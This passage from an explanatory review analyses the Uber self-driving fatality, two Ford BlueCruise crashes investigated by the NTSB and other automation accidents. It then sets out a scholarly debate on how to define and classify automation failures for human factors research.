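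The Uber car's operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had trained its operators to watch the road and banned phones, but managers rarely checked recordings from the in-car camera. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

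An earlier warning might have helped, but there was little time to give a useful one. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most drivers, who need about 1.5 seconds to react. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the software had detected an object but could not classify it, and operators would soon learn to ignore alarms that sounded for every such object. Better supervision of the operators, a second person in the car or working emergency brakes would have been more reliable safeguards than a better display.

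### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Many cars now on sale can steer and control their own speed, but the driver must still watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in 2024 involving Ford's system, BlueCruise. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph at night hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

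Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. According to the manual, the separate emergency braking system works up to the car's top speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to respond in conditions like these.

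The driver knew the car well and had driven it for more than 11,000 miles. The dashboard told him that hands-free mode was on, and a camera checked where he was looking. After five seconds of looking away, he would get an alert, but a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and his last five seconds went as follows:

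| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The system classed the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout. European safety testers use a stricter standard for their top ratings. A car must detect 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system meeting that standard should have detected his inattention. Detection might not have changed his behavior, because he had already received two alerts in that half-minute and had gone back to the screen after each.

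The road was lit and straight, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A woman ahead of him saw it and changed lanes in time, which is evidence that the hazard was avoidable. But she was driving an ordinary car without even cruise control, so attention was not the only difference between them. The NTSB also cites laboratory research in which people watching short clips of driving missed 57% of sudden hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. A driver on a quiet motorway has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

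In the other crash, in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone killed two people who had stopped on the motorway. The driver had been drinking and was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a test driver in the same position, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. More information would have done little to help a driver in her state.

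The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It recommended that Ford improve its driver monitoring and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It observed that expecting drivers to understand the system's limits is not an effective safety strategy, and it did not propose clearer explanations of those limits as a main remedy.

Investigators could not determine everything the San Antonio car had detected, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. By the end of 2025, the company had reported 35 crashes with its partial automation in use, three of them fatal, but the NTSB considers such reports incomplete.

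### Information that was missing, hidden or unused

A better display can help only if there is information to present and someone who will act on it. For each case, the table shows whether the information existed and whether it reached the operator.

| Operator | Did not exist at the time | Existed, but did not reach the operator | Available to the operator, but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX pilots, first accident | A message that MCAS was active | The description of MCAS, and the disagreement between the sensors | The turning of the trim wheels |
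| Zurich controller | The visual conflict alert, disabled that night | The TCAS commands, and Karlsruhe's warning | Both aircraft at the same height on the radar |
| Tupolev crew | A consistent rule on whom to obey | The command to the Boeing to descend | Their own command to climb |
| Uber's operator | A correct prediction of Herzberg's path | The detection of an object 5.6 seconds ahead | The view of the road |
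| San Antonio driver | Any known recognition of the Honda as a hazard | The 65 mph limit on responding to stationary vehicles | The view of the road, and two alerts |

Designers can do most about the problems in the third column. Problems in the second column require better sensors, software or rules, because even a perfect explanation of the Uber software would have described an object of uncertain type. Those in the last column depend mostly on attention, staffing and training, though design also contributes. For example, a system that does nearly all the driving gives people little reason to keep looking at the road.

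The last column is also the most vulnerable to hindsight bias. Calling the trim wheels "available" assumes that pilots with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings could have recognised what the wheels' movement meant. The audible alert in Zurich is hard to classify because the computer issued it but nobody heard it.

### What counts as an automation failure

The automation was still operating in each of these cases. MCAS responded as designed to a faulty sensor, TCAS gave the two crews properly coordinated commands, and the Ford's cruise control treated stationary vehicles as Ford had decided it should. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the differences between kinds of automation failure. Many experiments test how people cope when automation fails, but researchers have rarely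 specified which failures make a fair test.

Most of the events above would not count as automation failures if the term covered only breakdowns, but a definition that included any mishap involving automation would be of little use for predicting how people respond. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose nuclear experiments had given different results for different kinds of automation, use three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition. They then propose an initial classification of automation failures and related difficulties for the people involved.

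Of the objections raised in the fifteen commentaries that followed, the one closest to the subject of transparency is in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024). The paper argues that the main task of human factors research is to specify how an interface conveys what automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. This fits the first MAX accident, where the pilots lacked that information. It fits the Tupolev less well, because its crew received the command and had to choose between two authorities.

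Another proposal, from van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, is to classify failures by what they require of the operator. They point out that Skraaning and Jamieson's categories rest on the visible symptoms of design problems, and they add a classification based on an established distinction between skill, rules and knowledge. Skilled behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, rule-based behaviour applies a known procedure to a recognised situation, and knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning out a problem for which no rule is ready. The Tupolev's crew had conflicting rules, so clearer procedures would help in such a case. The first MAX crew needed knowledge of the system because they had to reason about a function they did not know existed.

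Other commentators questioned where the automation ends. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures in a system of several people and several machines. Überlingen is a good example, since it involved two crews, a controller, technicians and a second control centre. But widening the boundary makes the term "automation failure" less specific. Chiou (2024) discusses this limitation in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* and favours keeping several definitions rather than settling on one. Some commentators also complained that some of the categories overlap and do not link causes to effects.

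Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted to start a discussion about how experimenters should make "automation failure" testable. Their case for that narrower aim is strong. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, people could find the error on the screen. An experiment modelled on Überlingen would instead give them two credible instructions that conflict, and one modelled on San Antonio would have them use a working system for hours before presenting a hazard it was never designed to handle.
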